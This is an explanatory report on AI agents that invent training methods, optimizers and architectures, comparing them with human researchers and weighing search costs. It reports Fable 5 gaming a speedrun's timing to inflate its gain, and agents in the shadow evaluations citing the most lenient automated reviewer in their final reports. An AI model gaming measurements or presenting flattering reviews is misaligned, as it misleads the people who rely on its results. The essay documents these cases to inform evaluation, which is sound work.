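The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these numbers over three to five benchmarks. If two benchmarks are at 0.8 and 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.4. If the second falls to 0, the geometric mean does too, so a method can't succeed by doing well on one benchmark and neglecting another. Methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions did not count.

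For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented every idea and trained the model with it three times. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero after the check on general abilities.

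The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted one idea and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best score from about 150 methods. Some of that advantage is luck, as it was in InnovationEval. If all 150 methods were equally good, the best score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations better than average by chance.

Luck can't explain the whole result, though. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Methods also kept their effect on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all of the tests where an automated auditor held longer conversations. These checks show that the methods work, but they only compare models with and without the methods, so they don't measure the agents' lead over human researchers.

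Few of the methods were fundamentally new. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which extends a published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. When the team added a language model that rejected insufficiently novel proposals, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas had scored 36 and 41, respectively. In the audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

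Chen and colleagues also found that agents performed similarly in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. Agents in both groups still drew on human knowledge through the literature. In a test on sycophancy, removing the literature survey lowered the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, although each version ran only once.

The agents had to write a paper first, so it is unusually easy for a person to see what an agent did and why it expected the method to work. But the methods became more complex over the course of a run, with no clear benefit from the complexity. Later methods were both more complex and better, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and performance weakened or reversed.

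### Why the agents won one contest and lost the other

About 150 half-hour training runs take 75 GPU-hours, a fortieth of what each agent had in InnovationEval, so the amount of computation does not explain the difference.

Much of the difference comes from what the agents had to beat. SDPO was a finished method that its inventors had developed through experiments, while the 28 researchers supplied untested first drafts. Epoch's agents also started from a strong baseline, where the easy gains were already gone. The small models in the other study had many faults that nobody had yet addressed with published techniques, so an agent could make progress by finding a suitable one and adapting it.

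Short experiments also suit agents particularly well. An agent that can't tell which of 150 ideas will work can try them all if each test takes half an hour. Older evolutionary searches used the same strategy, but with worse proposals. The strategy becomes impractical when a fair test of one idea takes days. Chen and colleagues expect such long tests to slow down work on harder failures, which may only appear when a model works on a task for a long time.

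An earlier Anthropic experiment fits the same pattern. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The measure was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (result − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. After 800 hours of combined work, nine agents reached 0.97 on a chat dataset, well above a baseline that people had tuned. Anthropic says this cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work. Here too, a program could score every attempt.

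But an automatic score isn't enough on its own. InnovationEval had one, and so did ResearchGym, a benchmark from February 2026. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers from leading conferences, removed the method each had proposed and kept the data, the scoring code and the earlier methods. An agent running on GPT-5 beat those earlier methods in only 1 of 15 evaluations. GPT-5 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the failure rate is out of date, but the agent had the same difficulty finding ideas that beat good human work, even with a score to optimize.

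### Speedruns and other fixed scores

In the simplest version of automated research, an agent gets some training code and one number to improve. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program for this. The agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and measures the loss on text kept out of training. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else.

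Karpathy ran this kind of search for about two days on code he had already tuned by hand. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. It added a missing multiplier that made attention more selective, applied regularization to a group of weights that had none, and corrected AdamW's settings. When Karpathy tested the changes on a model of the same design with twice as many layers, they still worked. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The changes were repairs and better settings that an expert can understand at a glance, and none was a new kind of training method. Owen and Bye count this sort of work among the things AI can already do.

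In the modded-nanogpt speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Speedruns can produce methods that matter elsewhere, such as Muon, a human-invented optimizer that first became known through its speedrun records. In 2025, researchers at Meta turned the contest's history into a benchmark in which an agent received the code for one record and had to reproduce the next. The agents of the time struggled even when given detailed hints about what had changed.

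More recent models have gone beyond reproducing records. In a similar contest on CIFAR-10, the goal is to train a network to 94% accuracy on a single GPU as quickly as possible, and the record was 1.98 seconds. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts to beat it without internet access, and only Fable 5 succeeded, cutting the time to 1.83 seconds. Its method trained the network first on images shrunk to 24×24 pixels, then on 28×28, and on the full 32×32 only at the end. The smallest images have 56% as many pixels as the full ones, so the early steps are much quicker, which saves more time than the slightly longer training adds.

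This trick was new to the CIFAR-10 contest, but people had long used it to train networks on ImageNet. Opus 4.8 also came up with it but never tried it, on the mistaken assumption that the fastest versions of airbench, an earlier and slower record-holder, already used it. Given an easier starting point, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 saved time mainly by shortening an unnecessarily long training schedule.

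Fable 5's raw timings suggested a 22% improvement, but only 7.6% remained after people removed the changes that exploited how runs were timed. The model had moved data preparation to before the clock started, resubmitted the same code to try to get a faster machine, and waited 60 seconds before each run to let the GPU cool down. Although a speedrun has one of the clearest scores in machine learning, people still needed a careful audit to separate real training improvements from these timing tricks.

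### Research without an automatic score

Most research has no such number to aim for. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents could not have memorized the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and so knew the problems well, then judged the results.

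The agents did all the engineering without help, but they made little progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both of their papers. The agents misjudged what counts as publishable research, responded unimaginatively when an experiment proved flawed, and failed to abandon dead ends properly. They also managed their resources badly and drifted from their instructions. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways.

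The agents were better at criticizing their work than at acting on the criticism. According to R&D World, they reviewed their own drafts with several automated tools, which raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance. The agents nevertheless continued in the same direction, gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited its verdict in their final reports.

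Two papers are a very small sample, and publishing at NeurIPS is hard for people too. But the set-up covers a part of research that benchmarks leave out. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that earlier evaluations, in which agents did well, were limited to narrow tasks whose success is easy to check.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found a similar contrast with a broader set of tasks. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. On tasks that a program can check, the length that leading models can handle has been doubling about every four months. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers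 to score.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluation designs useful. The designs were improving, though. METR rated those from a year earlier as clearly below its bar and those from newer models such as Opus 5.5 as borderline above it. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on such tasks is hard to track because there are few of them and each needs an expert's judgement. OpenAI reported that week that its models also do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

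### What the AI companies report about their own models

OpenAI has made the most direct statements about a model improving other models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the company's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own. A researcher gave Sol a loosely worded prompt to find the right training configurations, choose suitable GPUs, start the training and check that everything was running properly. This skilled work used to take an engineer. As described, though, Sol was carrying out a training process, and the researcher didn't ask it for a new method.

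In July, OpenAI gave more details of how Sol had improved the company's systems, as the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi reported in 程 (2026), *OpenAI公布GPT-5.6自进化秘籍！翁荔被曝回归*. Sol rewrote kernels that run OpenAI's models for users, cutting serving costs by 20%. It also improved speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, so that text appears faster. Like most of AlphaEvolve's results at Google, these improvements make a model cheaper to run without changing how it learns.

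Anthropic's clearest example comes from Chen and colleagues, two of whom work there. They gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and raised the model's score in an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 training examples, at least a hundred times fewer than published training pipelines use. The agent could choose only the data, not the training method, and the audit measured only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix. Still, this is rare public evidence of an AI system improving the training of a leading model rather than a small stand-in.

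These modest examples seem hard to reconcile with a much larger claim about Anthropic. After examining the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings, including METR's view that AI doing research and development probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

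Agents could speed up research this much without inventing anything. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes into work agents can do, such as writing code and running experiments, and let s be how much faster they do it. Then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

With p = 0.6 and s = 10, the whole project goes 2.2 times as fast, even if people still come up with all the ideas. These values are illustrative, but they show that METR's estimate is compatible with the agents' failures in InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations. By the same formula, the speedup with p = 0.6 can never exceed 2.5, however fast the agents become. For a larger speedup, agents would have to take over some of the remaining work, which includes choosing what to try.

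The public can't tell how much AI agents already contribute to inventing training methods at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. If Claude has invented an important training method, its description may well have been redacted.

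## Agents that rewrite a model while it trains

Lion, Muon and the architectures that agents designed in 2025 and 2026 were all finished before anyone used them. A researcher can use the formula for Lion in another project and compare results with others who have tried it. In autumn 2026 two groups instead let an agent change the design during a training run, which produces a design specific to that run.

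Engineers have sometimes rewritten the learning rate schedule of a large language model by hand partway through training. VeLO also varies its behaviour during a run, but the network that controls this behaviour stays the same. An agent can replace the whole update rule in response to something unexpected.

### An optimizer with an agent in the loop

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Optimizers*, introduced a system called OPAL, in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 controls two programs. The updater contains the code that changes the weights at every step. The analysis program calculates statistics about the training. A run repeats this cycle:

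1. The model trains for a few hundred steps with the current updater.
2. The analysis program measures whatever the agent has asked for, such as the size of the gradients in each layer.
3. The agent reads the results and may rewrite either program. It remembers earlier decisions from the same run but nothing from other runs.
4. Training continues with the new code.

One useful statistic is the cosine between consecutive gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A negative value suggests that each step partly undoes the last one, so the steps are too long. In one image model, the agent measured a cosine of about −0.22 for a small component and halved that component's learning rate.

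### Four results on Amharic

The most informative test is training a language model of 125 million weights on Amharic from scratch. The task comes from Goldfish, which trained small models for 350 languages with one standard recipe, without tuning it for each language. The score is the number of bits needed to encode a sentence of new text, so lower is better.

| Training recipe | Bits per sentence |
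|---|---|
| Standard recipe, with AdamW | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the standard recipe | 81.11 |
| Best fixed recipe after a learning rate sweep | 80.89 |
| OPAL, starting from that recipe | 80.73 |

OPAL improved on the standard recipe by 2.37 bits, but a sweep, which means training with several learning rates and keeping the best, improved on it by 2.59. The best learning rate was 20 times the standard value, used with a larger weight decay. Against the tuned baseline, OPAL's advantage is only 0.16 bits.

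The sweep took four full training runs, though, and OPAL took one, which is a real benefit for someone who can do only one run. But this is mostly evidence that an agent can reduce tuning, and much weaker evidence about whether changing the optimizer during training beats a good fixed optimizer.

The log of the last run in the table points the same way. The agent had 200 opportunities to act and changed a program at ten of them. These were its changes to the updater:

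| Update (of 64,626) | Change |
|---|---|
| 323 | Switch 48 weight matrices from AdamW to Muon; plan a learning rate that rises until update 1,600 and then falls steadily to zero |
| 1,615 | Halve both learning rates; double Muon's weight decay |
| 6,783 | Raise Muon's momentum from 0.95 to 0.975 |
| 7,106 | Put the momentum back, because the loss had risen |
| 8,075 | Lower Muon's learning rate again |
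| 9,044 | Cut AdamW's learning rate to 0.7 of its planned value |
| 11,628 | Raise it to 0.85 |

An expert can follow every line. The updater did not change again after the first 18% of the run, so most of training used an ordinary fixed recipe with Muon. Two of the nine alternative fixed recipes that Bai and colleagues tried also used Muon, but neither had a learning rate near the best one from the sweep. A person who had tried Muon with a learning rate near that one might have matched 80.73.

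### Image generation and corrupted data

The gains on images were larger, as measured by FID, which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones (lower is better). On the image generator LightningDiT-XL/1, OPAL scored 1.83 and the official recipe 2.18 when both used guidance, a technique that steers the model more strongly towards the requested kind of image. Without guidance, they scored 4.33 and 5.15. The team retrained the official version themselves and got about the same scores as the model its inventors had released, so the baseline is sound.

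The official recipe is not a tuned baseline, however. It uses AdamW, and one of the agent's first changes was to switch most of the weights to Muon. On a second generator, RAEv2-B, the official recipe already used a version of Muon, and OPAL's advantage was smaller, 3.19 against 3.39. Some of the gain on LightningDiT may therefore come from Muon. Training LightningDiT with a fixed Muon recipe would have shown whether it does.

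A better case for reacting during a run comes from an experiment with corrupted data. Bai and colleagues inserted four stretches of random images and labels into the training of a small image classifier without telling the agent. OPAL's test accuracy fell by 50 points in the first stretch and 66 in the second, and the fixed optimizers did about as badly. The agent then wrote a rule that holds back any batch whose loss is far above that of recent clean ones. Its accuracy fell by only 12 points in the third stretch and not at all in the fourth, while the strongest fixed optimizers still lost 28 to 76 points each time. A person could have written this rule in advance, but would have had to guess what would go wrong.

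### Repeats, waiting time and runs that got worse

Most of these experiments ran only once, and a few ran three times. That is weak evidence for a difference as small as 0.16 bits, especially because the agent adds its own randomness.

Waiting for the agent also slows training. If training stops during every decision, a run takes 1.30 to 4.39 times as long, so a 24-hour run would last between 31 and 105 hours. If OPAL instead lets training continue and applies the edits when they arrive, the factor falls to between 1.01 and 1.14. However, edits sometimes arrive too late to take effect. In the LightningDiT run, the agent had to write the same diagnostics three times before they worked. The agent's calls cost $6.42 in that run, compared with about $510 for the GPUs.

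OPAL's gains shrink when people have already tuned a short run carefully, as in the modded-nanogpt contest. *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) tested a similar agent on nine small tasks, with three language models and three runs for each combination. With Opus 5.5, the agent raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 55.8% to 62.6%. Tuning the learning rate alone gave no improvement on that task. With the older GPT-5.5, the agent made results worse on several tasks. On Burgers' equation, a standard problem in fluid dynamics, the average error rose from 0.041 to 0.141. On an image task with some wrong labels, average accuracy fell by about a point, and the standard deviation between runs grew from 1.7 to 7.1 points.

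### Programs inside the network

OPAL changes only the optimizer. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (November 2026) describes an agent that can also change the data, the loss and the architecture. doubleAI is a startup led by Amnon Shashua that launched a product for making code cheaper to run, as Constantin reports in *doubleAI’s Maxwell rewrites code as it runs to cut compute costs* (2026). The paper on the agent is the company's early report on its own work and describes "early signs".

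The agent's main tool is the code layer, a small program that it writes and inserts into the network as an extra layer. To find what the network is failing to learn, the agent uses the phantom gradient, a measurement it devised while working on nanochat, a small language model. While an ordinary gradient is used to adjust the weights a network already has, the phantom gradient estimates what doubleAI calls unmet demand, meaning help that the network needs but does not yet get. The agent ranks candidate programs by how well they meet this demand and inserts the best one. Gradient descent continues to train everything else, including how much the network relies on the new layer.

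The reasoning behind code layers is that gradient descent often finds shortcuts that work only on the training data, whereas a program applies the same rule to every input. doubleAI tested this on CLRS-Text, a set of classical algorithm problems written as text. A transformer learned to solve problems of the sizes it had seen but failed at sizes in between, even after twice as much training, as if it could sort lists of 8 and 16 numbers but not 12. Code layers raised accuracy at the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%.

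That is a large gain, but on a favourable test. Computer science textbooks cover classical algorithms, so the agent probably knew the rules already. Sutton warned against researchers building their knowledge into AI systems, and here an AI agent does something similar by putting the rules into the network. doubleAI acknowledges that code can't capture the countless statistical patterns in large datasets, and those make up most of what a language model learns.

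In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the model the agent acted on. It used a code layer that reads its hidden states, the numbers passing between its layers. Its accuracy on two mathematics contests, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, rose from 64% to 71%. Each contest has only a few dozen problems, so the gain may be a handful of extra correct answers.

Other groups have had agents edit the weights of finished models directly. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that GPT-6 Astra raised a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing about 0.016% of its weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model edits its own weights. An edited weight is a number, so people can't read it the way they can read a layer written in code.

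### A layer that calculates gradients

doubleAI calls many of the agent's layers "alien". Its example is a layer that calculates gradients of hidden representations within a single forward pass and uses them to correct the network. Normally, a forward pass only produces a prediction. The gradients come from a separate backward pass, which needs the right answer and takes place only in training.

A language model can get around this because text supplies its own answers. By the time the model predicts the tenth word, it can see whether its prediction of the ninth was right. For the last layer of a network, the calculation is short:

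g = Wᵀ(p − y)

Here p lists the model's probability for each word, y is 1 for the actual word and 0 for the others, and W is the matrix that turns the hidden representation h into word scores. Moving h in the direction g increases the error, so the correction subtracts a little of g from h. This is the textbook formula, and the agent's code may use a different one.

Suppose there are only two words, "cat" and "dog", and h contains a score for each. The model gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%, but the next word is "dog". Then p − y is (0.8, −0.8), and subtracting part of it from h lowers the score for "cat" and raises the score for "dog". If the layer carries this correction forward, the model adapts to a text about dogs without any change to its weights.

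A reader could check such a program line by line, confirm that it uses only earlier words, and delete it to see whether the loss rises. But the program sits inside an opaque network, the reverse of Celo2's arrangement, and the reader could not interpret its inputs. In a real model, h contains hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers whose meaning depends on how the rest of the network has trained. So an expert might see exactly what correction the layer calculates but not why it helps or on which texts it would make predictions worse.

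doubleAI also compared layers that the agent added during training with the same layers present from the start, and found that the timing made a difference. The code alone therefore doesn't determine a layer's effect.

"Alien" may still be too strong a word for this example, because an expert would at least know where to start understanding it. DeltaNet, the human-designed form of linear attention, corrects its memory S by adding β(v − Sk)kᵀ. The gradient of the squared error ½‖Sk − v‖² with respect to S is (Sk − v)kᵀ, so DeltaNet already takes a step of gradient descent for every token in its forward pass.

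### Whether a field can understand designs made for one run

Researchers came to understand Adam and Lion because many people could study the same formula. Some found the error in Adam's proof, and others worked out the constraint hidden in Lion. A design used in only one run doesn't get that attention. OPAL's schedules differ from run to run, and the published loss curves show the outcome of whole runs, so researchers can't use them to separate the effects of individual edits.

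An OPAL run leaves unusually good records. The log contains each edit and the agent's reason for it, and some of the reasons are easy to verify. In one run the agent noticed that the numbers in one matrix were around 15, where the 16-bit format in use can only represent steps of 0.0625. Rounding would erase small updates, so the agent switched to a more precise method for that matrix. Sometimes it ran an experiment, training at 1.5 times the official learning rate, then at 2 times, then at 1.5 again, and keeping the rate at which the loss fell faster. But a stated reason can be mistaken, as the agent acknowledged earlier in that run when it wrote, "My explanation from last time was wrong".

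For a field, it matters more whether lessons from one run help with the next. Lu and colleagues tested this by having a second agent study finished runs and collect what it learned in a playbook of written advice and a library of code, both open to inspection. The score below is the improvement over the ordinary recipe, divided by the standard deviation of that recipe's runs. For example, the vision transformer's gain of 6.8 points scores 20, because ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 0.34.

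| Method, with Opus 5.5 | Three familiar tasks | Three new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without playbook or library | 10.48 | 8.71 |
| Agent with both | 14.33 | 8.23 |
| Agent with both, first edit kept unchanged | 14.56 | 6.82 |
| Library code without an agent | 9.71 | −21.80 |

On familiar tasks, the first edit alone worked as well as the full series of decisions. Researchers could publish such an edit as a fixed recipe and study it like any other. On new tasks, later decisions still helped, and the library code on its own did very badly, bringing the vision transformer down to 35%, well below the ordinary recipe.

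The written advice transferred better than the code. Opus 5.5's best score on new tasks, 9.75, came after the first round of updates, when the playbook contained mostly general rules, such as checking what each group of weights does before changing its optimizer. Later rounds added recipes for the three familiar tasks, and the score dropped. Without help, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 had done much worse than Opus, but the final playbook raised GPT-5.5's score from 1.18 to 6.54 and GPT-6.1's from −0.01 to 6.87.

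Researchers could probably understand one-run optimizers roughly as engineers understand troubleshooting. They would know the common faults and usual remedies, and could explain a particular run afterwards, but would have trouble predicting the next one. Explaining a run properly also requires repeating it with an edit removed. This takes little compute for the models in these studies but is infeasible for most training runs of leading language models, where researchers would have to rely on the log.

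Code layers are harder to study than optimizer code and more important to understand, because they remain in the finished model and run every time someone uses it, while an optimizer runs only during training.

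## What the cases show about search, scale and readability

The table compares the eight cases. The rival is the strongest human design that anyone has set against the machine-found one.

| Case | Form of the design | Strongest human rival | Largest scale tested | Adoption | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search, 2016–2021 | Architectures and short formulas | Transformer with the best human modifications | 3 billion weights (squared ReLU) | Small parts, such as Swish inside SwiGLU | Readable, partly explained |
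| Lion | Formula | Muon | 7.5 billion weights | Google's model for ad clicks | Readable, partly explained |
| VeLO and Celo2 | Weights of a small network | Muon | 8 billion weights (VeLO, which failed there) | None disclosed | Opaque, though the steps around Celo2's network are readable |
| DiscoRL | Weights of a network | MuZero | Full video games, no language models | None disclosed | Opaque |
| AlphaEvolve | Code | Kernels and scheduling rules by Google's engineers | Gemini's training and Google's data centres | In use at Google | Mostly readable |
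| Agent-designed architectures | Code, or an order of known layers | Gated DeltaNet-2 | 3 billion weights | None known (LFM2 came from a search without agents) | Readable, barely explained |
| Agent-invented training methods | Code with a written description | SDPO | An early version of Opus 4.8 (training data only) | None disclosed | Readable |
| Agents that rewrite a model while it trains | A series of code edits | Fixed recipe with a tuned learning rate | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (one added code layer) | None disclosed | Edits readable, effects often unclear |

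Everything in the adoption column is readable, and most of it is modest. Swish is a small part of a layer, and AlphaEvolve's kernels don't change how a model learns. As far as public evidence shows, people designed the main parts of today's leading language models, including the transformer, AdamW, Muon and GRPO.

That could still change. Sutton's lesson carries over to AI design if more search finds better designs, if results from small tests hold at large scale, if the search spaces people set up don't limit how good the designs can get, and if the gain is worth the compute the search uses. Each of these conditions is uncertain in AI design. They held almost automatically in Go, where the rules fix which moves a program can make, and a practice game takes little compute and is the same game as the real one.

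### More search and better designs

Search improves with computation, at least on problems with an exact score. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models, with up to 512 calls each, on three geometry problems from AlphaEvolve's collection, such as packing 26 circles into a square. The best score rose smoothly with computation. Larger models made more progress per call, but each call also used more computation, and accounting for this removed much of their lead.

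Their fitted curve shows how quickly the returns diminish. Let V be the score, with 1 for the best published result, T the number of rounds and N the number of proposals per round. Then

log(1 − V) = β₀ + a · log T + b · log N + c · log T · log N

With one proposal per round, log N is zero, so doubling the rounds multiplies the remaining gap, 1 − V, by 2ᵃ. For circle packing with a model of 8 billion weights, a was −0.602, so each doubling removed about a third of the gap. For placing 16 points so that the largest and smallest distances between them are as similar as possible, a was −0.208, so each doubling removed only 13%. Halving the gap therefore takes about 3 times as many rounds on the first problem and 28 times as many on the second.

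Luck also matters a lot. Some of the ten runs with identical settings got stuck at a low score and never recovered. Xing and colleagues then split the same budget over ten parallel runs and gave more calls to the promising ones. This raised the average score by 12.3% over the best standard method, with the same model and evaluator.

Agents that do machine learning show a similar flattening. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 30 past contests from Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. The agents' average percentile rank was 81.5 after 24 hours and 83.1 after 72 hours, though this may understate the progress because places near the top are harder to gain. In *ResearchGym*, an older agent typically stopped improving after about nine hours and spent the rest of its budget on retries and near-identical experiments.

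Some earlier agents had got worse with longer searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues traced this to noisy scoring. When they fixed the data splits, hid the answers from the agents and picked the final design with data that the search had never used, longer runs helped again. So the benefit of extra search depends on the quality of the evaluator.

It is less clear how much the evolutionary part of these systems adds to asking a language model many times. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. One evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as a fresh request, because the prompt has to include earlier programs. With equal numbers of tokens, evolution beat independent requests by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It won by 23 to 28% in the other three, all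 on the same geometry problem, where editing a good solution kept improving it. An apparent fivefold win on a scheduling task disappeared when the team inspected the program and found that it had placed only 3 of 300 transactions.

These margins probably understate evolution's advantage, since independent requests had almost stopped improving by the end of the comparison while evolution was still improving. The bitter lesson favours methods that keep improving as computation grows, so this difference matters more to it than the margins do. A ranking at a single budget can't show which methods will keep improving. In the same team's *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the strategy that looked worst on one task with a single run was best with forty runs.

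Of the eight cases, DiscoRL supports this premise most strongly, because a larger search over harder games produced a much better rule than LPG. Celo2 is a reason for caution, since a better human-designed structure let it beat VeLO with far less computation.

### Small tests and large models

The history of human designs provides the best evidence on when rankings from small proxy tasks hold at full size. According to one earlier estimate, better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the best-known improvements in small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. It estimated that the untested improvements contributed less than another factor of 10.

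Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that help more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues measured this with the compute-equivalent gain, f(C). A new method with compute C / f(C) does as well as the old one with compute C. If f is 2 at every scale, a small test is enough to measure it. But when they compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before them, f was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch to an early transformer gave a gain of 352 times. A better balance between model size and training data gave a further gain of 3.7 times. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the progress the team could reconstruct.

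Different slopes produce this effect. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−p) with the old method and as C^(−q) with the new one, where q is larger. Then f(C) grows as C^(1 − p/q). If p/q is 0.8, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. A design that needs twice as much compute as its rival in a small test would need about a third as much at 10,000 times the scale.

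A small test can therefore mislead in two ways. It can favour a design whose lead fades at larger scale, which careful teams guard against by retesting the winners in larger models, as Chen and colleagues did with Lion. It can also reject a design that would have won at full size, and retesting only the winners doesn't catch that error. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms may perform worse at small scale but better at large scale, so a search that drops every early loser could discard a design as important as the transformer.

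The problem may be limited to major changes. In the same experiments, improvements to transformers since 2017 gave about the same gain at every size, and so did switching from plain gradient descent to Adam. Small tests may therefore be adequate for components like these. The study's models had at most 29 million weights, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation, and it could be smaller with better-tuned LSTMs.

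*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading of these findings. Developers may have produced methods that suit large budgets because their budgets kept growing, in which case a search aimed at a fixed budget might turn up improvements that nobody has looked for. If the dependence on scale is a property of good algorithms in general, however, automated research would run into it too. The usual model is

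capability = A · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, so better algorithms always help. In the paper's extreme alternative, capability can't rise above T² without more compute, however good the algorithms become.

### Search spaces and starting points

The early searches could find only designs that people had made it possible to express, so the search that found Lion could never have found Muon. Language models can write any program, but people still choose the goal, the evaluator and how the problem is set up.

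*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested how much the set-up matters by comparing methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. One method only showed a language model a random selection of its earlier working programs and asked for more. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, on six of the nine problems.

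One of the nine is an inequality where a lower bound is better. The record before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and every method reached 0.3521 but no lower. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and every method they reran reached 0.3482. On these rounded figures, the human reformulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as the search had. Expert advice about circle packing in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which reached its best published result in three of three runs with the advice and one of three without it.

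More human knowledge isn't always better, though. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI-driven research on computer systems, describes a task where evolution from a simple greedy program produced a better result than evolution from a stronger one. The stronger program restricted the search to small adjustments. The paper recommends starting from three to five different programs.

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models as evolutionary searchers on eight tasks. The most successful models made frequent small improvements close to the best solution so far, and models with more novel proposals did no better overall. Such small steps are a good way to refine a known design but seem unlikely to replace it with a fundamentally different one. However, the study used old models such as GPT-4o. Newer systems are capable of more than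 refinement, since in October 2026 they overturned a central assumption of theoretical computer science.

I expect the cap to matter less as agents learn to reformulate problems themselves, but in the published cases people nearly always did the reformulating.

### Whether the gain repays the search

A search that tries 1,000 candidates, each with one ten-thousandth of the compute of a full training run, uses a tenth of that run's compute in total. If the winning design saves 10% of the compute in a full run, it recovers the compute used by the search after one run, or after ten runs if it saves only 1%.

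A ten-thousandth of a run is a small test. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a candidate at that cost could have a hundredth of the weights and a hundredth of the data. For a model with 100 billion weights, that means testing on 1 billion. A careful company would want to retest the best designs at larger sizes, perhaps like this:

| Stage | Designs | Cost of each, in full runs | Total |
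|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Medium tests | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Large tests | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The total is now half a full run, and four-fifths of it goes on checking. The search repays its cost on average if

p · n · s > 0.5

where s is the share of compute the design saves, n is the number of full runs that use it, and p is the chance that the search produces a design that works at full size. With s = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the company needs more than ten full runs. A design that passes every test and then ruins a full run costs as much as two such searches. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company might reasonably decline to search for a new optimizer and still search for faster kernels.

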